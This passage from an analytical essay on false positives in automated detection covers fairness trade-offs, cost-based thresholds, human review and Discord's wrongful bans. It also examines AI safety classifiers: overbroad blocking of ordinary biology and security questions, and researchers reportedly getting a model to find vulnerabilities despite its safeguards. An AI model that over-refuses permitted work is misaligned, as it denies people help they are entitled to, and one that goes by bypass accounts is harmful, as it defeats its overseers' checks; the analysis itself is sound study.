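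Investigations probably rose because the threshold was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled worthy of investigation, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the rise. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

### Why precision and false positive rates conflict

Amsterdam's original model had higher precision for non-Dutch applicants but also a higher false positive rate. This is possible because the two groups had different base rates. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *s* the share of its targets that the system catches, *r* its false positive rate and *v* its precision. The earlier formula for the ratio of correct to wrongful actions then becomes

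*v* ÷ (1 − *v*) = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × (*s* ÷ *r*).

Solving for the false positive rate gives

*r* = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × *s*.

If two groups have the same *v* and *s* but different base rates, *r* must be higher in the group with the higher base rate, unless the system never acts wrongly or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

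Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with 100 targets in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups, the system catches 80% of the targets with a precision of 50%. It correctly acts on 80 people in the first group and 160 in the second, and wrongly acts on another 80 and 160. The false positive rate is 80 ÷ 900, or 9%, in the first group and 160 ÷ 800, or 20%, in the second.

A designer can equalise both precision and false positive rates only by letting the system catch a different share of each group's targets. To lower the second group's false positive rate to 9% at the same precision, the system would have to catch only 36% of that group's targets, compared with 80% of the first group's.

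*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2017) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. It considers three conditions. A score of 60% should mean a 60% chance of the target in every group, and likewise for other scores. People with the target should have the same average score in every group, and so should people without it. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

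The theorems don't imply Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing the disparity in false positive rates will always increase the disparity on another measure. They rule out equality on every measure, but a more accurate model can reduce several disparities at once.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later criminal records in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new charge within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica called the tool biased because of this difference.

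Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, defended it by arguing that it was equally precise for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants had a new charge, so a judge could read the score in nearly the same way for both. Both sides' figures were correct. Overall, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had a new charge, so a tool with similar precision for both groups would have had similar false positive rates only if it had flagged far fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended.

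Precision matters to a judge deciding how much to trust a score, and it is a reasonable standard if a flag leads only to a careful check. But it is of little use to a defendant who would not reoffend, whose chance of wrongly getting a high score is the false positive rate. That rate, which ProPublica used, is more relevant when the action itself does serious harm, as detention does.

### When the label misstates the disparity

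Both measures can mislead if the label is a proxy. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 innocent welfare applicants, and investigators wrongly labelled 50 in the first group and 200 in the second as suspicious. A model that copies the investigators perfectly makes no errors when checked against their labels, so it looks fair. When checked against whether applicants were actually innocent, its false positive rates are 5% and 20%. The hospital algorithm that used health spending as a proxy for need would have passed a similar check, because Black and White patients with the same score had about the same health costs.

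A fair system can also look unfair when researchers use arrests to measure crime. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two districts commit a crime, and a model flags exactly those people. Police arrest 80% of the offenders in one district and 40% in the other. If a researcher counts everyone who wasn't arrested as innocent, the model appears to have wrongly flagged 40 of 840 people in the first district, a false positive rate of 5%, and 120 of 920 in the second, a rate of 13%. The model appears to treat people in the less policed district much worse, even though it made no mistakes in either.

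The same doubt applies to COMPAS, because its label was a new charge. If police charge Black offenders more often than White offenders for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from the label. Neither side's figures can show how large that part is.

Prost and colleagues show that much of a proxy label's error cancels out when groups are compared, if the proxy's precision and coverage are similar across the groups and its errors relate to the system's decisions in similar ways. A team should therefore check a sample of labels within each group, not only overall.

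### Choosing the groups and the sample size

Which groups to check first depends on the proxy. For unusual logins, the team might compare the false positive rate among travellers and people who share a computer with the rate among other users. For predictable wording, it might do the same for language learners and people who write formal reports. *BAID* (2025), a set of tests for AI-text detectors, covers demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic. Combinations of traits also matter. Stowe and colleagues found little effect of race overall, but detectors flagged non-White English learners much more often than White ones.

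The group label may itself be a poor proxy. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticised researchers for treating authors at American institutions as native speakers, since many grew up elsewhere. Such mislabelling usually makes a disparity look smaller than it is. If the true false positive rates are 2% and 0.5%, and a fifth of the people in each sample belong to the other group, the measured rates will be 1.7% and 0.8%.

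Comparisons should also use cases of the same type. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that some apparent differences between groups of writers come from the conditions in which each group usually writes. Comparing exam essays with other exam essays of similar length avoids much of this problem.

The number of cases depends mostly on how small a difference the team wants to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, *r*₁ and *r*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

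7.84 × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

cases. For false positive rates, these must be cases that reviewers have confirmed as innocent.

| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---:|
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 0.57% and 2.0% | 1,000 |
| 15% and 18.3% | 2,000 |
| 0.57% and 0.86% | 13,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.032% | 68,000 |

The third row uses the 22% difference Amsterdam found between women and men, with an assumed 15% of men wrongly flagged. The last row uses Pangram's false positive rates. Pangram says its rate for non-native English is not significantly higher than its overall rate, but it could easily miss a threefold difference if it tested fewer texts than that row lists.

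When targets are rare and the service knows each account's group, the team can avoid most of this work. It can audit each group's suspensions separately, as it did earlier for the whole service, and compare the resulting false positive rates.

A team that tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if no disparity exists. Stowe and colleagues made 64 comparisons and divided their significance level by 64 to allow for this. Retesting a suspected disparity on fresh cases is another good safeguard.

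### Reducing a disparity

Before changing anything, the team should find out whether the extra errors come from misread records or from the gap between the proxy and what it stands for. If the detector misreads one group's records, perhaps because it handles foreign addresses badly, engineers can fix that without a trade-off. If innocent people in the group really do satisfy the proxy more often, the best remedy is a proxy that more closely matches what the system is meant to detect.

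A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words, is one closer proxy for AI-written text. A person writing unaided would match the pattern only by chance, so detecting it does not depend on the writer's style, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes. This method works only for models whose developers add a watermark, and it would still flag a student who used such a model for permitted translation.

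Deleting group membership from the data is rarely enough, because other features can stand in for it, as they apparently did in Amsterdam. Reweighting the training cases can remove a measured disparity, but as the pilot showed, the correction may not last when the applications change. Adjusting a detector for one group can also increase the errors for another. When Smirnov calibrated a detector on formal essays, its false positive rate on them fell from 68% to 42%, but in some versions the rate for another group of writers rose as high as 80%. The team therefore has to measure the error rates for every group again after each change, on cases it did not use to make the correction.

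If the disparity remains, the team can limit the consequences of a flag or stop using the system. Liang and colleagues advised against using the detectors available in 2023 to judge students' work, especially that of non-native speakers.

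## Setting the threshold and the safety margin

Somebody has to set the threshold, the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more targets but also makes the system act against more innocent people, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the target is present in a given case. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful action and C_FN the cost of a miss, with correct decisions costing nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because it does harm only if the target is absent. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. The system should therefore act when

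*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose wrongly suspending an account does $50 of harm and leaving a bot active does $500. The threshold for suspension is then a 50 ÷ 550, or 9.1%, probability that the account is a bot. At exactly that probability, eleven suspensions hit ten innocent owners and stop one bot on average, so they cause $500 of harm and prevent $500.

The estimated harm of a miss should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a spammer can open a new account within minutes, suspending the old one prevents little harm, however much damage spam does. The estimated harm of a wrongful action should include what the innocent person loses, which a company may be tempted to leave out because it doesn't bear that loss.

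The probability also has to reflect how common targets are in the population. Because targets are rare, developers often train a model on equal numbers of targets and non-targets. If such a model gives an account a 90% chance of being a bot, the odds are 9 to 1. On a service with 999 innocent accounts for every target, the odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. A team that compared the uncorrected 90% with its 9.1% threshold would suspend an account it should leave alone.

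### The ceiling set by the proxy

In the million-account example, 900 targets and 4,995 innocent accounts satisfy the proxy, so an account that certainly satisfies it still has only a 15.3% chance of being a target. Suspending the account is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 4,995 ÷ 900, or 5.55, times as much harm as a wrongful suspension. Below that ratio, suspensions do more harm than good at any threshold, and the team would do better to switch the system off.

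With *b* as the base rate and *c* as the share of targets that the proxy covers, the minimum ratio is

[(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*] × (*q* ÷ *c*).

Halving *q* halves it. If targets were ten times as common, it would fall to 0.55, and the system would be worth running even if a wrongful suspension did somewhat more harm than a miss.

Usually the detector is less than certain. Let *h* be the probability, given the score, that the account satisfies the proxy. Of the 994,105 accounts that don't satisfy it, 100 are targets, or 0.01%, so

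*p* = *h* × 15.3% + (1 − *h*) × 0.01%.

Combining this with the cost rule shows how sure of the proxy the system has to be.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a wrongful suspension | Required probability of the target | Required probability of the proxy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | Never act |
| 5 | 17% | Never act |
| 10 | 9.1% | 60% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Suspend every account |

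A team that reaches the last row has probably misjudged the costs, or should be checking people before they can open an account.

These figures assume that the score carries no information about the target beyond what it reveals about the proxy. Any additional information changes the ceiling. Among accounts that satisfied the proxy, one earlier detector flagged 95% of the targets but only 20% of the innocent accounts. Its precision was 30%, so acting on its flags is worthwhile once a miss does 2.3 times as much harm as a wrongful suspension. For the detector that tended to pick out innocent accounts, the ratio is nearly 13. A team can find out which situation it is in by auditing real cases near the proposed threshold.

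### The price of a safety margin

A safety margin is a band of probably harmless cases that a system deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. A team can see the margin's downside only by counting the extra cases blocked each time it lowers the threshold. For example, if a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, the team would count how many of the 100 harmful requests and the 999,900 harmless ones are newly blocked at each lower threshold.

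| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked for each additional harmful one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 80 | 500 | 6 |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 | 300 |
| Low | 99 | 50,000 | 11,250 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only four more harmful requests and blocks another 45,000 harmless ones, or 11,250 for each additional harmful request caught. A team that thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block should therefore stop at the middle threshold. It might approve the low threshold if it looked only at the overall average, which is about 505 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one. If a miss could kill thousands of people, even the low threshold may be too high.

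### Fable 5's classifiers at launch

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of vetted organisations, partly because of its skill at hacking. Fable has additional classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This fallback does less harm than a refusal when the classifier is wrong, which justifies a lower threshold.

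In its launch post, Anthropic said it had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain this was enough. One reason was a test in which models of this class did better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and said it preferred an early release with overly broad safeguards to a later release.

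The company reported that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. That share includes correct blocks, and a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and the classifiers fired independently on 0.25% of requests, they would interrupt about 4.9% of sessions.

The cybersecurity margin soon grew. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored Mythos to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless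 requests during routine coding and debugging, but the post doesn't give a rate for these errors before or after the change. (When Anthropic made a separate, hidden safeguard visible in June, it had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives.)

In the same post, Anthropic explains why it blocks requests that it knows are probably harmless. Classifiers sometimes miss things, and people look for wordings that get past them. If the boundary is set well inside the range of harmless requests, a trick that gets slightly past it lets through only harmless ones. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon case, which involved routine defensive work, and that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. By its own account, the miss did almost no harm to the public. But it kept Anthropic from offering Fable for nearly three weeks, which may have influenced where the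 company put the new boundary.

### The August rewrite

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) says that the company launched Fable "with almost all biology queries blocked" and has since rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content. Staff described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5, the newer fallback model.

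The post mainly describes a change to the proxy, though its diagram shows a moving boundary, which looks like a new threshold. Raising a threshold lets through the lowest-scoring requests that were previously blocked, including any harmful ones. Better rules can let through a question about cholesterol while still blocking one about growing a pathogen. A drop in fallbacks could come from either change.

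It also leaves the number of missed harmful requests unknown. Suppose the old classifier caused 20,000 fallbacks, including 100 for harmful requests, and the new one causes 3,000 on the same traffic. Either of these invented results would be an 85% fall:

| | Harmless fallbacks | Harmful fallbacks | Harmful requests newly missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old classifier | 19,900 | 100 | – |
| New classifier, good result | 2,905 | 95 | 5 |
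| New classifier, bad result | 2,980 | 20 | 80 |

Almost all fallbacks were harmless to begin with, so harmless fallbacks fall by about 85% whether the classifier misses 5% or 80% of the harmful requests it previously blocked. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that false positives fell a lot, but it doesn't show how many of those harmful requests the classifier now misses. It also doesn't give the false positive rate, which would require the number of harmless requests.

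Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests (dual-use means useful for both good and harmful purposes). It gives no miss rate in the August post or in the posts announcing Fable's launch, its return in July and its successor. In the launch post, Anthropic reports that Fable complied with none of the harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests in an outside partner's test, but it doesn't give the number of requests. The post refers readers to the model's system card, a longer technical document, for a fuller evaluation of the safeguards.

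Anthropic also used the 85% figure for two different quantities. In August it was the fall in biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, used it for the fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first fall could be smaller than the second if the fallbacks include research questions that Anthropic still means to block.

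The September post has a similar problem with cybersecurity. It first says that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", then that users of the programming tool Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the fall came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The old policy was meant to block those requests, so allowing them reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling requests apart. The post doesn't say how much of the 60% comes from this change.

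The term "false positive" can hide a disagreement about what a classifier is meant to detect. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope Anthropic has chosen, which includes dual-use research. By that definition, the classifier works correctly when it fires on a vaccine researcher's virology question and the researcher gets a response from Opus 5. The same result would be a false positive if the classifier were meant to detect people who want to build a weapon.

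### Arguments over the wide margin

Anthropic mainly argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that people who intend it can disguise their requests as research. Harmless work often resembles harmful work. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on a toxic part of snake venom.

Anthropic also argues that waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone. This seems the stronger of its two arguments. If Fable had not come out in June, biologists would have used Opus 4.8, the model the fallback gave them anyway, so the early release did them little harm and helped people in other fields. But the argument weakens with time. Once Fable was available, the classifier in use should be compared with the best one Anthropic could have built by then,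 and the first major revision for biology took two months.

A threshold can't be set from the severity of a catastrophe alone, because even enormous harm has to be multiplied by the chance that a request is harmful and by how much blocking it would help. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable gave a fallback when the journalist asked "What is protein?" the day after launch. No estimate of the harm from a biological attack can justify blocking that question, because the answer is in school textbooks and would not help an attacker. The classifier couldn't tell a school question from dangerous research. Fable was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared.

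Professional biologists have a more serious complaint, because Anthropic accepted that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development after the August rewrite. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported both Anthropic's claims for the model in drug discovery and a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. In a post about support for scientists, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to its Opus models for now. The rewrite mostly helped people with everyday questions. The scientists who could gain most from a stronger model remained restricted because their questions look most like the target.

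Security researchers can object that attackers and defenders both need to find vulnerabilities, so a classifier that blocks the topic stops defenders from fixing their own software. One tester's early results, described by longform.social, suggested that Fable's classifier flagged cybersecurity requests in general, not just malicious ones. That is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which the classifiers block ambiguous requests as well as clearly harmful ones. Fable's refusals delay defenders but don't hinder attackers who can get the same help from another model. Anthropic partly conceded the point when it let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities.

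Anthropic has not published how many harmful requests it catches in the margin, or how much more Fable would have helped with them than the fallback model does. Settling how wide the margin should be would require both figures.

### Evidence about who is asking

The same request for help with a virus can be harmless from a vaccine laboratory and dangerous from someone else. A classifier that reads only the conversation has to treat both cases alike, but a verification programme adds evidence about who is asking. Anthropic had earlier exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisation was legitimate, complied with its policies and had good information security.

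Anthropic now runs two larger programmes. The Cyber Verification Program reduces safeguards for security teams working on systems they are authorised to protect, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It gained three levels of access in October, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Life Sciences Verification Program offers biologists models with more permissive safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both programmes as routes to a later model. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for biology and asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to show that their research fits their institution's mission.

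In a hypothetical example, a million people want help with a virology task, and 100 of them (one in 10,000) are malicious. A tenth of the legitimate users apply for verification, and 90% of those pass. All the malicious users apply, but only 1% pass.

| | Legitimate | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verified | 89,991 | 1 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Not verified | 909,909 | 99 | 1 in 9,200 |

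If a miss is 50,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, minimizing expected harm means blocking when the chance of malice is above about one in 50,000. The system should then help the verified users and block the others, even though both groups make the same request.

Now suppose the malicious users work for a government that can set up a convincing laboratory, and 20% of them pass. Verified users are then more likely to be malicious than the rest, at about one in 4,500 compared with one in 11,000, even though verification still rejects most malicious applicants and accepts most legitimate ones. This happens because most legitimate users never apply, so only 9% of them end up verified, compared with 20% of malicious users. A programme provides useful evidence only if a malicious user is less likely than a legitimate one to end up verified, counting those who don't apply.

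Verification also produces its own false positives. A legitimate independent researcher may be unable to prove an affiliation, so the restrictions stay in place for people outside established institutions.

### Combining detectors

Many systems use more than one detector. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of targets and flag 1% of innocent cases, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Targets caught | False positive rate |
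|---|---:|---:|
| One detector alone | 90% | 1% |
| Act if either fires | 99% | 1.99% |
| Act only if both fire | 81% | 0.01% |

Acting when any detector fires reduces misses but adds false positives. Requiring all of them to fire does the opposite. If two detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and their mistakes are not independent, the combined false positive rate is between 1% and 2% when the system acts on either detector, and between 0% and 1% when it requires both.

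A common compromise is a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens every case, and a stronger one examines only the cases it flags. The screen can have a low threshold because its flags do no harm. Suppose it catches 99% of targets and flags 10% of innocent cases, and the second check confirms 95% of those targets and 1% of those innocent cases. The cascade catches 94% of targets with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second check can't recover the 1% of targets that the screen missed, so a team should choose the screen's threshold mainly to avoid misses.

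A second check of the same proxy removes few of the false positives that come from the proxy itself. In the million-account example, the detector suspends 4,745 innocent accounts that satisfy the proxy and 994 that don't. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates must agree before an account is suspended, the 994 fall to about one. But the two detectors still suspend 4,508 of the innocent accounts that satisfy the proxy, because both usually detect the proxy correctly. Precision rises from 13% to 15.3%, the ceiling for this proxy. To do better, the second check has to look at something else, such as the owner's identity.

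Checking the same case repeatedly can also act as an "either" rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that scores an answer again after each token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if any score passes the threshold. If each of 1,000 scores had an independent 0.001% chance of a false alarm, about 1% of harmless answers would be stopped early. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later detector that averages scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single high score is less likely to block an answer.

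### Refusal rates of two classifier generations

The two papers describe successive generations of classifiers Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first generation, one classifier reads the user's request and another reads the answer, and either can block the exchange. An early prototype prioritized catching harmful requests and refused far more often than later versions. The improved system refused about 19 more of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues also found that describing permitted content in the constitution was essential to limiting wrongful refusals, consistent with the method Anthropic later used for Fable's biology classifier.

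The second generation is a cascade. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes, screens every conversation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the request and answer together, and the system decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. At the same threshold, the probe alone would have refused about 110 times as much.

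Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is misleading when it calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", because the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any correct refusals. Calling it an 87% drop from the first generation is also misleading, because that figure compares results from different tests. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs directly, the older one refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the fall was about a third. A cascade without the probe refused even less, at 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computing power as the final system.

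In several experiments, researchers set the threshold so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then compared how many harmful ones it caught. Fixing the false positive rate is practical when nobody can agree on how bad a miss is. It still implies a trade-off, since a team that won't go above 0.1% has decided that catching the next harmful request isn't worth refusing additional harmless ones. The limit also applies only to the population used to set it.

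A threshold that blocks few inputs in one collection can block far more in another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set one probe to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, adding the probe raised the refusal rate by 18 percentage points, from 8% for the language model without any safeguards to 26%.

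In their main experiment, they put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and blocked a prompt if any safeguard flagged it. They measured wrongful refusals on the same 100 prompts.

| Safeguards | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|
| None | 8% |
| Worst single safeguard | 39% |
| All seven, predicted from separate tests | 60% |
| All seven, predicted if their refusals were independent | 81% |
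| All seven, tested together | 83% |

The 60% is the share of prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. It is below 81% because the safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts. But together they refused 23 more that none had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, one by adding instructions and the other by altering copies of the prompt and taking a vote. These changes caused new refusals when combined with each other and with the other safeguards.

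Five of the seven barely reduced the share of harmful answers when used alone, so many of the extra refusals gave little protection. The 83% figure is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, since the prompts were chosen to look alarming and the model is old. The gap between 60% and 83% is more useful to a designer because it shows that separate tests can seriously understate the false positives of a combined system. The order of the checks can also matter. If they only read a request, rearranging them changes how much computation they need but not the final decision. If one of them rewrites the request, every later check receives the altered version, so the team has to test the complete system in the order it will run.

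## Choosing the action, the review and the appeal

A system that flags an account can send a warning, ask for proof of identity, suspend the account or call the police. It needs less evidence for an action that would do less harm to an innocent person.

### Six actions in order of harm

| Action | What an innocent person loses | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A moment's attention | Nothing to undo |
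| Extra check, such as a code sent by text | A minute or two, if they can pass it | It ends when they pass |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Some quality in the answer | Use another tool |
| Temporary hold | Use of the service while it lasts | Lift it, though the lost time is gone |
| Permanent ban | Messages, photos, contacts, customers | Restore the account, if the data still exist |
| Report to the police | Possibly their liberty or their reputation | The sender can't control what follows |

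Which action is harsher can depend on the circumstances. An extra check amounts to a ban for someone who no longer has the phone number on file, and a short hold at the wrong moment can do lasting damage. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action. Organisers said the account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). Restoring it could not recover the audience it would have had that afternoon. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of activity. A day later it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that its automated protections had wrongly taken the account down.

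The same month, Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That is faster than most appeals, but it could still have been too slow for No Kings.

A designer can't always choose the action. American law requires online services that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house, which passes reports to the police. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent the clearing house more than 2.6 million reports about child exploitation in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A company that must report still decides how carefully to check a match before treating it as abuse material.

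### Why one score can justify a check but not a ban

The cost rule for setting a threshold compares acting with doing nothing. A system with several possible actions also has to compare them with each other. Suppose an action does *L* of harm to an innocent person and prevents *B* of harm when the target is present. If the probability of the target is *p*, the action's expected net benefit is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

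The table applies this to a suspicious account, with invented costs. A text-message check costs an innocent owner $2 and prevents $400 of harm from a bot or hijacker. A temporary hold costs $15 and prevents $450, and a ban costs $50 and prevents $500.

| Probability of the target | Check | Hold | Ban |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13% | **$50** | $45 | $22 |
| 30% | $119 | **$125** | $115 |
| 60% | $239 | $264 | **$280** |

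In the million-account example, 13% of the flagged accounts are targets. At that rate, the check is worth more than twice as much as a ban, because it stops most of the harm and causes innocent owners little trouble. A ban is still better than leaving the account alone, so a team that considered only those two options would ban it.

A harsher action is better than a milder one when *p* is greater than *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the extra harm it does to an innocent person and *b* is the extra harm it prevents. Moving from a check to a hold adds $13 of harm to an innocent person and prevents another $50, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 13 ÷ 63, or 21%. Moving from a hold to a ban is worthwhile when *p* is above 35 ÷ 85, or 41%.

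An extra check also produces evidence. Suppose the service asks all 6,594 flagged accounts for a code, and 98% of innocent owners and 10% of targets pass. About 115 innocent accounts and 770 targets fail, so 87% of the accounts that fail are targets, and a hold or even a ban becomes reasonable. The check works less well against people who can buy phone numbers in bulk. If 70% of targets pass, 69% of the accounts that fail are still targets, but the check stops only 257 of the 855 targets.

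To get this benefit, the system has to wait for the result. Google's systems disabled Dunnagan's account while he was still trying to verify his identity.

### What human review adds

When people complain about automated decisions, companies often reply that a person reviews those decisions. How much this review helps depends on how often the reviewers overrule the system when it is wrong.

The million-account system flags 855 targets and 5,739 innocent accounts. Suppose people review every flag before any suspension and uphold 95% of the correct ones, or 812. The result then depends on what share of the wrong flags they also uphold.

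| Wrong flags upheld | Wrongful suspensions | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| No review | 5,739 | 13% |
| 90% | 5,165 | 14% |
| 20% | 1,148 | 41% |
| 2% | 115 | 88% |

Review multiplies the ratio of correct to wrongful suspensions by the percentage of correct flags that reviewers uphold divided by the percentage of wrong flags they uphold. The reviewers in the third row uphold 95% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones, so the ratio rises by a factor of 4.75. Those in the second row uphold 95% and 90%, a factor of only 1.06, so the company pays for 6,594 reviews and precision barely improves. Reviewers who tossed a coin would halve the number of wrongful suspensions, but they would also halve the number of correct ones, so precision would stay at 13%.

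The quality of a review depends mostly on the evidence. A diligent reviewer who sees only the login records the detector used is judging the same proxy, so she can clear only the accounts whose records the detector misread. She upholds the other 83% of the wrong flags, and precision rises to 15% at best. To do better, she needs to learn something about who is using the account, perhaps by contacting the owner through an older address.

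At ten minutes each, 6,594 such reviews would take about 1,100 hours, which is a good reason to send the text message first and give the reviewers only the accounts that fail.

Meta is moving this work from people to language models. Wallace, citing the Financial Times, reports that models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Some employees worry that the company is moving too quickly and not supervising the models enough, but Meta says the models find 10% more violations than people do and make 13% fewer errors.

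Even if Meta's figure is right, the improvement could be modest. If a model made 13% fewer errors of each kind than the reviewers who uphold 20% of wrong flags, precision would rise from 41% to 45%. The figure also does not measure whether the model and the detector tend to make the same mistakes. A model that is more accurate than people overall could still be a poor check on the detector if both misclassify the same jokes or family photographs.

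### A review that didn't control the action

In July 2026 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, admitted that it had wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts. Users had reported bans for posting images of chessboards, game textures and Minecraft inventories, all of which contain grids.

Discord's systems compare uploaded images with known harmful material, and a resemblance is only a proxy for harm. The company said that such matching can produce false positives, so staff review each flagged image before the system takes any action. In the meantime, the system is meant to pause the user's uploads. According to the statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), a bug turned that pause into a ban and stopped the system from lifting the ban automatically, so it stayed in place after staff had cleared the accounts.

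In *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), Windows Central found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban, and according to Discord, no reviewer did. The reviewers may have made the right decision thousands of times without affecting what happened to the users.

The support team counted about 8,200 accounts from May until the week before the statement, and 200 more over the following weekend. Discord's chief technology officer gave the earlier number as about 8,000. The company says it has restored all of them, though users disputed this in a note attached to its post on X. Windows Central pointed out that 8,000 is very small compared with Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, but that doesn't show what share of Discord's bans were wrong.

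Even with the same matching and review, Discord could have caught this bug by counting each day how many accounts were still banned after staff had cleared them. That count should always be close to zero, and it would have started to climb in May. Holds that expire unless a reviewer renews them would also have limited the damage. If the review queue breaks or is overloaded, such holds lapse, which frees innocent people but also some guilty ones. That is usually a good trade for suspected spammers, but it may not be for people suspected of distributing abuse images.

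### Matches that the police treated as proof

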